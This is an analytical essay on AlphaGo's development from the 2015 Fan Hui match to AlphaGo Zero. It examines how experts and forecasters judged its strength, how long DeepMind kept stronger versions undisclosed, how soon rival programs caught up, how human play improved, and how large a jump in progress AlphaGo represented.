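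The people involved still could not talk freely. Huang wrote on 1 February that he was not allowed to discuss AlphaGo's current strength before the match. The European Go Federation's *In the “aftermath” of AlphaGo* (2016) lists questions that Fan Hui could not answer, including whether AlphaGo had used far less time than he had and whether he had been in top form. The referee's report, which was already public, gave AlphaGo's time in the first game.

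The *Nature* editor Tanguy Chouard told a press briefing on 26 January that the journal wanted to stimulate debate about transparency in artificial intelligence (Akpan, 2016, *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game*). The *Nature* paper explained AlphaGo's methods in detail, but everything outsiders could learn about its strength dated from October. The announcement therefore disclosed the Fan Hui match, but not anything DeepMind had built since.

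### The programmers

The people on the mailing list knew how strong the existing programs were, and several reacted mainly to the size of AlphaGo's lead. Simon Lucas, who had predicted a win against top players within ten years, could not think of another mature, strongly contested AI problem on which a new system had improved so much over the old ones.

In Coulom's thread, Hiroshi Yamashita asked only whether AlphaGo was really 1,200 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone. He had predicted in 2011 that programs would overtake the best humans by about 2015, so the date can hardly have shocked him. But his trend line gave no reason to expect one program to be several ranks stronger than all the others.

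David Fotland wrote on the list that the breakthrough was as important as the invention of Monte Carlo tree search. He also told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented", which does not quite fit his comparison, since Monte Carlo tree search would be the precedent. That method improved the best programs by ten ranks in about six years. AlphaGo's lead over its rivals was smaller, about five ranks, but the public learned of it all in one day.

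Other programmers were more surprised that DeepMind had got position evaluation to work. Brian Sheppard had written Maven, a program for Scrabble, where evaluation is fairly easy because a player who scores more points usually wins. He knew of earlier attempts to evaluate whole Go boards, but none had made him confident that the approach could work inside a Monte Carlo search, and he was "blown away". Kato had once imagined a network for evaluating positions but had not believed that anyone could train it in practice. He attributed DeepMind's success to cloud computing power.

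Coulom, whose 2014 guess of ten years had done much to support the claim that AlphaGo came early, announced the news to the list under the subject line "Game Over". He congratulated DeepMind, wrote that he was proud of Huang, his former student, and thought it a pity that AlphaGo would not enter the UEC Cup. Netimperative quotes him as saying that it "happened faster than I thought". It is unclear how much faster he meant, since the win came years earlier than he had guessed in 2014 but was close to what he had predicted in December 2015.

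Ingo Althöfer, a professor of mathematics and vice president of the association that publishes the ICGA Journal, admitted that he had misjudged convolutional networks. When he and a colleague discussed a research proposal almost a year earlier, he had advised mentioning the networks but not making them a central topic. He now called this the worst failure of his mathematical intuition so far. The first two papers on such networks in Go had come out in December 2014, so he seems to have given this advice after the evidence was public.

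Detlef Schmicker replied that Althöfer was not alone. When Schmicker took up computer Go, a friend who had earned a doctorate in neural networks in the 1990s told him that such networks would probably not generalise well. Schmicker suspected that the size of the new networks made a qualitative difference, which would explain why experience with small ones had misled people.

Some programmers were surprised by how little AlphaGo needed. Petr Baudis had expected new kinds of network. Another poster, who had always thought that a program would have to split the board into separate fights to reach professional strength, was surprised to find nothing about this in the paper. In *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, a thread on a Go players' forum, one player found the networks' ability to compete with established programs without looking ahead almost as surprising as the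 result itself. Another thought that amateur games from KGS were poor training material for a program meant to beat Lee Sedol.

Kato's enthusiasm cooled within days. He asked Althöfer why he cared so much about AlphaGo when it had left the big problems unsolved. Kato said programs still could not recognise a *double ko*, in which two repeating captures on the board affect each other, or solve complicated positions. He added that only a strong opponent could expose such weaknesses, as had happened on the 9-by-9 board in 2012. Kato worked on a rival program, but his objection was reasonable. Baudis agreed with much of it, and the five games could not settle the matter because Fan Hui started few complicated fights.

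People on the list also disagreed about how hard AlphaGo would be to copy. Baudis thought the next task was to find methods that needed far less computing power for training. Fotland expected several programs of similar strength within a year. He was already adding a neural network to his own program and knew of others doing the same.

The paper does not give the length of the project, which also affected how surprising the leap was. Darren Cook guessed that DeepMind had started on Go only after its work on video games wound down, and had therefore needed only six to eight months. Baudis found this implausible because both first authors had been computer Go specialists for years, and he thought the company had been interested in the game for most of its existence. Hassabis told reporters that the project had lasted about 18 months and had grown from two or three people to 15. That puts its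 start in mid-2014, so Cook's estimate made progress look two or three times as fast as it was.

### Researchers outside computer Go

Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, gathered comments from four researchers for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Francesca Rossi of IBM was clearest about timing, saying that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. She was reporting other people's opinions, and her wording is so close to that of the *Nature* paper that she may have been repeating it.

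Bart Selman was more interested in the method. He described AlphaGo as the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, and rated it a bigger advance in AI than Deep Blue. Deep Blue still ranked higher for performance because it had beaten the best human. But Facebook had published such a hybrid in November, and DeepMind had published a first attempt in 2014. Part of what impressed Selman was more than a year old, but a researcher who did not follow computer Go would have learned about all of it at once.

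Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, could not yet tell whether the result was as important as Kasparov's defeat, because the best player in the world was considerably stronger than Fan Hui. But he would not predict that humans would stay ahead much longer, because Fan Hui had not won a single game. That was true only of the formal games, as Fan Hui had won some of the informal ones.

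Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined known ingredients. Jonathan Schaeffer called the approach simpler and more elegant than earlier ones and saw "a huge leap forward". But in a second Scientific American piece, he said this was "not yet a Deep Blue moment". He pointed out that IBM's chess machines had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989, eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. By that comparison, AlphaGo was where chess machines had been in 1989, although he thought it might need only another year or two.

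### Go players and the October games

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, had worked on computer Go at London University about 40 years earlier. According to the Taipei Times, he said that machines were five to ten years ahead of where he had expected them to be. *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the association's press release of 27 January, states more precisely that he had expected a program to need at least another five to ten years to beat the top human players, which AlphaGo had not yet done. Either he put it more loosely to the reporter, or the newspaper shortened it. Toby Manning, the match referee, said that Go players had expected to wait another ten years or so for a program to reach professional level.

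Zhou Junxun (9p) had better grounds for a forecast than almost any other professional. He had played against programs since 1998, including MoGo and Zen, and he knew that Google and Facebook were working on the problem. The European Go Federation quotes him as saying that Fan Hui's defeat shocked him because he had not expected it until 2020. At its recent pace, Crazy Stone would have caught up with the weakest professionals that same year. Zhou seems to have judged the public programs well but underestimated AlphaGo, which was private, by more than four years.

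Professionals found the news more shocking than the play. These are some of their judgments, mostly from the first two weeks:

| Player | View of AlphaGo's strength in October |
|---|---|
| Ke Jie | Limited, but still amazing |
| Mi Yuting | A strong amateur, like a youngster trying to turn professional |
| Li Jie | Professional, with one almost perfect game |
| Shi Yue (9p) | Near professional level, much weaker than the top players |
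| Chang Hao (9p) | No match for a top player |
| Luo Xihe (9p) | Weak enough for him to beat with a four-stone handicap |
| Hajin Lee | Stronger than Fan Hui, by an unclear margin |

Cook copied the first three to the mailing list from a reader's comment on a Go blog, so they are second-hand summaries, probably translated, and the details may be wrong. The next three are translations of interviews, and Hajin Lee's comes from the British press release.

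Two of these judgments are hard to reconcile with the match results. Only two or three stones separate the weakest professionals from the strongest, so a player to whom Luo could give four would be weaker than almost any professional. Mi also placed AlphaGo below professional level. But AlphaGo had just won eight of ten games against a professional. Perhaps Luo and Mi thought Fan Hui, who had earned his rank in China before moving to France, no longer played at that level.

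Professionals also criticised AlphaGo's soft play and took it as a sign of weakness, according to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, a Go player's retrospective written after AlphaGo retired in 2017. In the American Go E-Journal's *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016), Myungwan Kim (9p) said he was shocked because the program "played like a human professional". After analysing the games, he described its play as gentle and rather slow, without fighting, in SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016). It reminded him of the patient Japanese style, and he wondered whether the training games had come mostly from Japanese players. They came from the Go server KGS.

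Kim and Fan Hui disagreed about what AlphaGo understood. According to a user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, Kim's analysis found that the program read positions well but did not understand *sente*, the initiative, or *aji*, the possibilities that remain around stones that look dead. Fan Hui told the European Go Federation that it seemed to know all such concepts. He had played it ten times, while Kim had only the records of five games.

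Those records were a poor basis for judging how strong AlphaGo could be. A poster on the mailing list argued that it was hard to put an upper limit on the strength of a player who had won every formal game. AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so when ahead it may give up points to play a safe move. A professional would mark that as a mistake. Another poster replied that, by Kim's account, AlphaGo had made an early mistake in the first game and was behind for most of it. Moves that put a player behind really are weak, so a preference for safe moves explains only some of the mistakes the professionals found.

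The handicap games against other programs were arguably better evidence, and Luo used them. He had played more than a hundred games against Zen, giving it nine stones, and had won more than he lost. He believed that AlphaGo won 70% of its games against Zen when giving it four stones. (The paper's figure is 86%.) Since he could give Zen about five stones more than AlphaGo could, he was confident he could give AlphaGo four.

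The International Go Federation's *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same four-stone result. It noted that several 9 dan professionals had recently struggled to beat the best programs at that handicap. The public record supports this. In the few well-publicised four-stone games of 2014 and 2015, professionals won about 70%, somewhat less than AlphaGo did against Crazy Stone and Zen. So AlphaGo did about as well as strong professionals when giving these programs a handicap.

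That comparison is rough. The human games were few, DeepMind's four stones were worth a little less than usual, and Baudis's warning about weaknesses that programs share also applies. Even so, Luo's nine stones are far more than the four to six that other professionals gave in public, perhaps because he played a weaker version of Zen or ran it on an ordinary computer. Anyone who read the paper on 27 January alongside the public handicap results had good reason to think that AlphaGo had already been close to the top professionals in October.

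### How common the surprise was

These reactions show that surprise was common among the programmers, researchers and players who spoke up, but they are not a representative sample, so they can't show what share of any group was surprised. Reporters on the day of an announcement look for people who can explain why it matters, and are less likely to quote someone who says it came about when they expected. Any programmer could write to the mailing list, but only those with something to say did, and many were congratulating former colleagues who could read every message. Some people, including the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, publicly disputed that the win had come so early.

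These reactions are also a weak guide to what people had believed beforehand. Apart from Coulom, Lucas, Schaeffer and Yamashita, hardly anyone quoted here had put an earlier forecast on record. Zhou's forecast of 2020 and Diamond's of five to ten years were recalled after the news, and Diamond had known about the match for months. Nobody has an obvious motive for inventing such a forecast, but people who have just heard that experts were wrong by a decade may well remember expecting the win later than they actually had.

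The expected wait also grew in later accounts. In May 2016, after the Lee Sedol match, Yuandong Tian of Facebook wrote in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* that many people had expected programs to need some 10 to 30 years to catch up with top professionals. The abstract gives no source for this, and 30 years is far longer than any dated forecast from the years just before AlphaGo. Ten years after the match, Hassabis wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo had beaten a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". The *Nature* paper had made that claim about beating a professional, which is easier.

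## Stronger undisclosed versions in 2016 and 2017, and how soon others caught up

The newest AlphaGo games Lee Sedol could study before his match were the five formal games from October 2015. DeepMind kept improving the program through the winter, so for six weeks after the announcement the Go world argued about a version it had already replaced.

### Predictions for March 2016

On 22 February Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that Lee Sedol judged AlphaGo slightly weaker than himself, based on the October games, and thought it had not had enough time to improve. He added that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess. He was wrong mainly about how soon programs would catch up with him.

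Lee became less sure the day before the first game, after watching Google present how AlphaGo worked. The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) quotes him as saying the program could imitate human intuition "a little bit" and that he should be a little nervous.

Other professionals were at least as confident in him. AlphaGo team member Chris Maddison said in the University of Toronto interview *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that professionals who had analysed the October games gave AlphaGo a 5% to 10% chance of winning each game. According to a second-hand summary on the computer-go mailing list, Ke Jie put its chance below 5% but said it could get stronger. Hajin Lee was an exception and gave it an even chance.

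The programmers on the list were divided. Petr Baudis said he would bet on Lee Sedol "any time" if somebody first explained programs' weaknesses to Lee. He expected AlphaGo to collapse in a long, confusing fight unless DeepMind had made another fundamental breakthrough since October. Another member had watched Hassabis tell reporters that he was quietly confident, and inferred that DeepMind already had a version at least as strong as Lee.

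Uberdude (2016) polled Go players on a forum in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*. Of 113 votes, 71% were for Lee Sedol, 20% for AlphaGo, and the rest for "too close to call". Even the 20% is too high, because at least five people seem to have voted for AlphaGo after the result. On the day the match ended, Uberdude congratulated the seven people who had predicted 4–1 to AlphaGo, but the stored poll shows twelve votes for that score.

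Several posters saw that AlphaGo's strength in March would depend on its progress in the five months after the October match, which they could not observe. One reasoned that if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo until it stopped improving and only then invited Fan Hui, the March version would be little better, but if the company had hurried to beat Facebook, the program could be far stronger by then. Uberdude extrapolated from AlphaGo's earlier progress. It had reportedly been about 3 dan in February 2015 and was perhaps 8 dan on the European scale in October, a gain of five ranks in eight months. At that pace it would gain another three by March, though he expected the gains to shrink.

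Forecasters with no special knowledge of Go did better. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 of them. The page shows a final forecast of 98%, but the question closed three hours before the third game, when AlphaGo already led 2–0. On 8 March, before the first game, the forecast was 65%, and a similar question on Metaculus was at 64%. Both had been fairly stable since early February.

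Individual forecasts varied widely around this average. In February one "superforecaster", a title for people with outstanding forecasting records, gave AlphaGo an 8% chance on Good Judgment Open, while others gave it 60% or more. When asked about betting, the forecaster agreed that a bet against AlphaGo at odds implying a 40% chance would be an obvious bargain, but declined to bet. The forecaster also admitted choosing 8% partly as a strategy for the site's scoring system.

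The professionals were estimating the strength of the program they had seen. Most forecasters presumably gave more weight to DeepMind's willingness to stage a public match for a million dollars, which a company is unlikely to do if it expects to lose 5–0. One result cannot show that 65% was the right probability, but the forecasters' reasoning suited the question better, because the professionals had detailed knowledge only of the program as it played in October.

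### The match and five months of improvement

Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, with two hours each per game. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. After the first game, the Korean professional Cho Hanseung said AlphaGo had improved greatly since October. In the second game, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), both sides used up their two hours, and AlphaGo made several creative moves that surprised the commentators.

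AlphaGo's progress surprised DeepMind too, and Maddison said that nobody had expected it to improve as much as it did. Internal tests gave the team some confidence, but they compared AlphaGo with other programs, and the match against Fan Hui was still the only measure of its strength against humans. DeepMind therefore knew much more than the public about how far the program had improved since October, but had little more evidence about whether it could beat Lee Sedol.

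By this time forecasters had come to favor AlphaGo. When it led 2–0, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of yes on *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected 78th move. Maddison said AlphaGo had given the move a one in ten thousand chance of being played. At that probability, AlphaGo's search would have barely examined the move's consequences. The loss fits Baudis's prediction that complicated fights would cause trouble, although Maddison warned that it is hard to tell which weakness was responsible.

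DeepMind did not publish the strength of the March version until October 2017, in Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. That paper calls the October program AlphaGo Fan and the March one AlphaGo Lee, and rates them at 3,144 and 3,739. The gap is 595 points, so the expected score of AlphaGo Lee against AlphaGo Fan is

1 / (1 + 10^(−595/400)) = 0.97

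The version that played Lee Sedol would have won about 97% of its games against the version professionals had studied. If a rank is worth 158 to 230 rating points, AlphaGo had gained between two and a half and four ranks in five months. Uberdude's extrapolation of three ranks was about right, and the slowdown he expected did not happen.

One can also estimate what this meant for the match. A poster in his thread noted that the website behind Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 gave him a 3% chance in a game against Lee Sedol, which implies a rating of about 3,510 for Lee Sedol. Then:

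| Version | Lead over Lee Sedol | Chance per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | −370 | 11% | 1% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 230 | 79% | 93% |

The first row is close to the professionals' estimate of 5% to 10% per game, so they seem to have judged the October program quite accurately. In the second row, 4–1 is the most likely score.

The second row probably overstates AlphaGo's chances, because DeepMind's ratings come mostly from games between programs. Successive versions learn in similar ways and may share weaknesses that only a human would exploit. A new version may also be especially good at exploiting the old one's habits. If only half of the 595 points carried over to games against people, AlphaGo would have had a 40% chance of winning each game and about a 32% chance of winning the match. Four wins in five games are too few to tell these cases apart. The rating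 games were also much faster, at five seconds a move.

DeepMind gained these points without changing the basic design. AlphaGo Lee's networks were larger and trained for longer. DeepMind also trained the value network on quick games played by the whole program, including its search, rather than by the self-play policy network alone. The results of these games were a better guide to who was winning. The improved value network made AlphaGo stronger, which then produced better games to train on, and DeepMind repeated the cycle several times. AlphaGo Lee also ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks, which evaluated positions faster than the graphics chips used in October.

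An outsider who had read the *Nature* paper could have guessed that larger networks and more training would help, but could hardly have known by how much. Even after the match, Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans", according to DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016).

### Master, the anonymous player

After the match, DeepMind again said little about AlphaGo's progress. Later in 2016 it published commentaries on the five match games and on three games AlphaGo had played against itself, but these gave no direct measure of AlphaGo's strength against people.

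On 29 December 2016 an unknown player named Magister began beating professionals on Tygem, an online Go server. The account changed its name to Master the next day, and after 30 games it moved to another server, FoxGo. It played about ten fast games a day with hardly any rest, and many people soon suspected it was a program. Gu Li, a 9 dan professional and co-founder of FoxGo, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first human to beat it. Master won all 60 games, including three against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, who knew in advance what it was.

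After the 59th win, a message in the server's chatroom revealed that Aja Huang was operating the account. Once the games were over, Hassabis confirmed on 4 January 2017 that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Huang and Fan Hui later disclosed that the operator had twice entered the wrong move, but Master still won those games.

This record measures strength against people directly, unlike ratings from games between programs. A player with a 95% chance in each game would win 60 in a row only about 5% of the time, so Master's chance was probably at least that high, a lead of 500 Elo points or more over its average opponent. The record sets no upper limit on that lead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rate Master at 4,858, roughly 1,350 points above the estimate for Lee Sedol. If that gap were accurate against humans, Lee Sedol would win about one game in 2,300, too few for any feasible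 number of games to confirm it. Nearly all 60 games were also very fast, which presumably hurt the humans more than Master.

Master is rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and DeepMind said in May 2017 that it was about three stones stronger. There is good reason to doubt the full gap, because the company also said that Master would not have the same advantage over top human players.

DeepMind hid AlphaGo's strength for 110 days, starting in October 2015. With Master, it hid only who had made the program, and for less than a week. Anyone on the servers could see from the first day that Master was beating professionals in every game, and could study its moves, so people following the state of the art learned of its strength almost at once. Only a few insiders knew that DeepMind had made it. But DeepMind must have had versions stronger than AlphaGo Lee for some time before 29 December, and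 nothing public showed this while it was developing them.

AlphaGo's public record changed what people expected of it. Before it played Ke Jie and a team of five professionals in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, pookpooi ran a forum poll in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*. Of 53 voters, 87% expected AlphaGo to win both events, whereas no more than a fifth had backed it against Lee Sedol on the same forum fifteen months earlier. AlphaGo won both, beating Ke Jie 3–0.

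### AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October 2017 DeepMind disclosed a still stronger program, AlphaGo Zero (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). It learned without human games, starting from random moves. One network both suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and the program used no roll-outs. At each position in its games against itself, the program ran a tree search guided by the network. DeepMind then trained the network to predict which moves the search preferred and who won the game. Because the search usually chose better moves than the network alone, each round gave the network better moves to imitate.

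AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat the version that had played in Seoul by 100 games to 0, under the same two-hour time limit. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 and beat Master 89–11. Without search, this network was rated 3,055, 89 points below the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui running on 176 graphics chips.

The same paper described AlphaGo Lee and Master for the first time, so the public learned how the later versions worked long after seeing them play:

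| Version | Games | Elo rating | Chips for playing | Result public | Version described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips | After 110 days | After 110 days |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | At once | After 19 months |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 to January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | At once, maker within a week | After 9 months |
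| AlphaGo Zero | Not given | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | October 2017 | October 2017 |

The delay in disclosing Master mattered most to other programmers. Master already used nearly all of the algorithm behind AlphaGo Zero, although it started from human games and kept the roll-outs and hand-designed inputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that switching to a newer type of network, with connections that let information skip layers, added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Until October 2017, people trying to copy AlphaGo were working from a design that DeepMind had abandoned by December 2016.

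### When other programs caught up

Eight days after the Lee Sedol match, Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi, a 9 dan professional, with three handicap stones, one fewer than programs had needed before. But AlphaGo had just won four even games against a stronger opponent. The first widely reported results that show how others closed the gap are these:

| Date | Program | Result | Months after the *Nature* paper |
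|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Zen | Beat Kobayashi Koichi (9p) with three stones | 2 |
| November 2016 | DeepZenGo | Won one of three even games against Cho Chikun (9p) | 10 |
| March 2017 | DeepZenGo | Beat Iyama Yuta (9p), lost to Mi Yuting (9p) and Park Junghwan (9p) | 14 |
| March 2017 | Fine Art and DeepZenGo | Each beat Ichiriki Ryo (7p) in an even game | 14 |
| January 2018 | Fine Art | Beat Ke Jie while giving him two stones | 24 |
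| May 2018 | ELF OpenGo | Facebook announced a 14–0 record against four leading professionals | 27 |

DeepZenGo was a new version of Zen that relied on deep neural networks, and Fine Art came from the Chinese internet company Tencent. Cho Chikun was past his best years, so DeepZenGo's one win in three games against him shows professional strength but not championship strength. Its March 2017 results put it near the top professionals, probably a little below them. Fine Art was stronger, and beat DeepZenGo to first place in that month's UEC Cup. Its win over Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap was only one game, but it is good evidence that a program outside DeepMind was clearly superhuman by the start of 2018.

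David Fotland's forecast of several similar programs within a year was nearly right if he meant similar to the AlphaGo of October 2015. DeepZenGo had probably reached about that level by November 2016, and by March 2017 there were certainly two such programs. That is fewer than "several" and two months late, but much closer than most forecasts about computer Go. If he meant that they would match AlphaGo's latest version, he was wrong, because Master had won its 60 games by then.

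DeepMind's lead looks like 12 to 13 months at each of three levels of play. AlphaGo won an even match against a professional in October 2015, and DeepZenGo won an even game against one 13 months later. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and DeepZenGo beat Iyama, Japan's strongest player, a year later. Master consistently beat the best professionals around New Year 2017, and Fine Art gave the best of them a two-stone handicap about a year after that. These comparisons are not equally convincing, and other programs may have reached the same levels earlier in private, as AlphaGo did.

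The others also had DeepMind's paper to work from. Fotland was forecasting how fast people could imitate a published method, which is easier than inventing it. These dates do not show how long Zen or Facebook would have taken without the paper.

### The method, the computing power and a usable program

As Baudis had warned, individual programmers would struggle to repeat AlphaGo's training, which took 1,450 chip-days. On the four graphics chips that Facebook had used to train Darkforest, running it once would have taken a year, not counting the self-play games or any failed attempts. Fotland's one-year forecast was therefore realistic only for groups with much more hardware. Baudis suggested skipping the self-play policy network, but this would have saved only 50 chip-days.

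AlphaGo Zero's design was simpler, but training it took more computing power. The published comparison of four TPUs with AlphaGo Lee's 48 covers only the hardware used for playing. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, that is 392 million seconds of play, or more than 12 years on one machine playing one game at a time. Finishing in three days would take about 1,500 such machines. The estimate is rough, since many games ended early by resignation and DeepMind may have organised the work differently, but a programmer at home had too little computing power to repeat the result, even with a full description of the method.

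Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the AlphaGo Zero paper, came out on 25 October 2017, one week after DeepMind's announcement. Its network started untrained, and volunteers around the world shared the work by running self-play games on their own computers. The program reached professional strength in 2018. In May of that year, Facebook released ELF OpenGo with its trained network, which anyone with a good graphics chip could use immediately. In 2019 the programmer David Wu released KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips. About three years after the Lee Sedol match, a small group could train a superhuman program from scratch.

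DeepMind never released a version of AlphaGo that people could play against or use to analyze their own games. In December 2017 it published a teaching tool with Master's estimates of the winning chances in 6,000 openings, but the tool didn't cover moves outside those openings.

### How human play improved

Professionals had access to AlphaGo's games long before they had a program of their own, and researchers have used this gap to study how people learn from machines. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They used Leela Zero to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have played. On average, the chance was 3.5 percentage points lower after the human move.

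This loss hardly changed between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and October 2017, then fell markedly, mostly during each player's first 50 moves. To check the cause, the researchers compared players who had access to the programs with men doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who did not, and found that only the players with access improved.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned from seeing the program's reasoning, meaning its candidate moves, their estimated winning chances and the sequences it expected to follow. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts this. From reading forums, he thinks that players mostly look for the moves where their winning chance drops, and that open programs may have helped simply by letting them absorb huge numbers of examples. A strong amateur who commented on his essay offered what seems the best explanation. A record of AlphaGo's games shows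 a surprising move but not why the obvious reply fails, whereas a player with a program at home can try that reply and see the refutation. Both explanations depend on people having a program they can use.

The date of the change is less certain than the study suggests, because Leela Zero played like a beginner when it was released. Leela, an older program by the same author, had offered neural-network analysis since February 2017. The fall in errors after October 2017 therefore reflects the gradual arrival of strong programs over the following months rather than a single release.

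Other studies confirm that play improved. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that move quality improved in a sample of 749,190 moves, especially early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that their quality barely changed for 66 years and then rose.

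Their results also show that players became better at trying new ideas. They call a move *novel* if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the data contains. Novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves before the strong programs, and 0.09 points lower afterwards. They also came earlier in the game.

Memorising the programs' preferred openings cannot explain all of this improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves also rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, even though about 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. The players have studied with programs similar to KataGo and may have picked up the same preferences, which could inflate their scores. But KataGo is much stronger than any human, so the moves it prefers are mostly good.

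## Was the jump in strength real, or an effect of secrecy?

When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, it was roughly five years ahead of the earlier trend in program strength. DeepMind's silence about the match explains almost none of that lead. Its silence during the ten months before the match mattered more, because its program overtook every public one in that time. Several months of very fast progress therefore looked to outsiders like a single step.

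Five years is only a rough estimate, though. Reasonable choices of the past rate, the rating scale and the comparison program give anything from less than two years to about seventeen.

### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years by dividing the progress since the last record by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracting the years that passed in between. In its example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

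The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 3,140 in DeepMind's tournament, and Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, was rated 1,929. At 230 points per KGS rank, the gap of 1,211 points is 5.3 ranks. Silver and colleagues used the latest available version of each rival, so Crazy Stone represents the public state of the art in 2015, and the gap needs almost no adjustment for time between the two programs.

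The past rate of improvement is harder to settle. Zen gained 1.3 ranks a year on KGS from 2009 to 2012, but close to one a year in Grace's data, which run into 2013. One rank a year is a fair summary, and at that rate AlphaGo was 5.3 years early.

Crazy Stone took 26 months to climb from 5 to 6 dan, which gives a slower rate. This estimate has the advantage of covering the years just before AlphaGo, but it rests on one program gaining one rank. At that pace, programs would have reached AlphaGo's strength more than eleven years later than AlphaGo did.

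| AlphaGo version | Compared with | Gap in ranks | Years at one rank a year | Years at one rank in 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Crazy Stone, 6 dan | 5.3 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Single machine | Crazy Stone, 6 dan | 4.2 | 4.2 | 9.1 |
| Distributed | Darkforest, 5 dan | 6.3 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| Single machine | Darkforest, 5 dan | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Distributed | Zen19X, 7 dan | 4.3 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
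| Single machine | Zen19X, 7 dan | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

Darkforest and Zen19X did not play in DeepMind's tournament, so the table places Darkforest one rank below Crazy Stone and Zen19X one rank above it. Darkforest is the natural comparison for AlphaGo's method because it also combined a neural network with tree search, but it was not the strongest public program. Tian and Zhu called it "on par" with Zen and Crazy Stone. By that estimate, its rows would be the same as Crazy Stone's.

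Zen19X is a generous comparison. According to *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, it reached 7 dan only on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind's announcement, so nobody could have included that rank in an earlier trend. At first it had played mostly handicap games against weaker players. Within three days it had also beaten two 8-dan players, one of them a European professional, though without the usual komi. On 7 February Zen, running on the same kind of server, beat Atsushi Ida (8p) with a four-stone handicap.

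The size of the gap depends as much on the conversion from Elo points to ranks as on the choice of program. At 158 points a rank, the other figure that DeepMind's tournament supports, the distributed version led Crazy Stone by 7.7 ranks, or almost 17 years of progress at the slower pace. But a poster in the KGS thread guessed that the copies of Zen and Crazy Stone in the tournament played at about 5 dan, a rank below their best on the server. If so, AlphaGo was only 4.3 ranks above the best public programs.

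Games against people give a rough check on this. Zen's results in the autumn of 2015 put it about three ranks below Fan Hui. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against him, which corresponds to a lead of 240 points, or about one rank. Together, these results put AlphaGo about four ranks above Zen. With so few games, they are consistent with a gap of anywhere from three to five ranks, so AlphaGo's lead was probably real but a little smaller than the tournament suggested.

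### The years when nothing improved

Zen first reached 6 dan in March 2012, in very fast games. One poster wrote at the time that taking even two years to reach the next rank would be "a major slowdown in progress". When AlphaGo played Fan Hui 43 months later, the best public rank was still 6 dan.

The apparent size of the jump depends on whether the trend is taken from before or during this stagnation. The years from 2012 to 2015 alone give a rate of zero, which makes the jump infinite when measured in years of progress, an absurd result. Extending the earlier trend of one rank a year from March 2012 predicts that programs would be 3.6 ranks stronger by October 2015. AlphaGo was 5.3 ranks stronger, which put it only 1.7 years ahead of that trend. On this view, two thirds of the jump was a return to the earlier trend.

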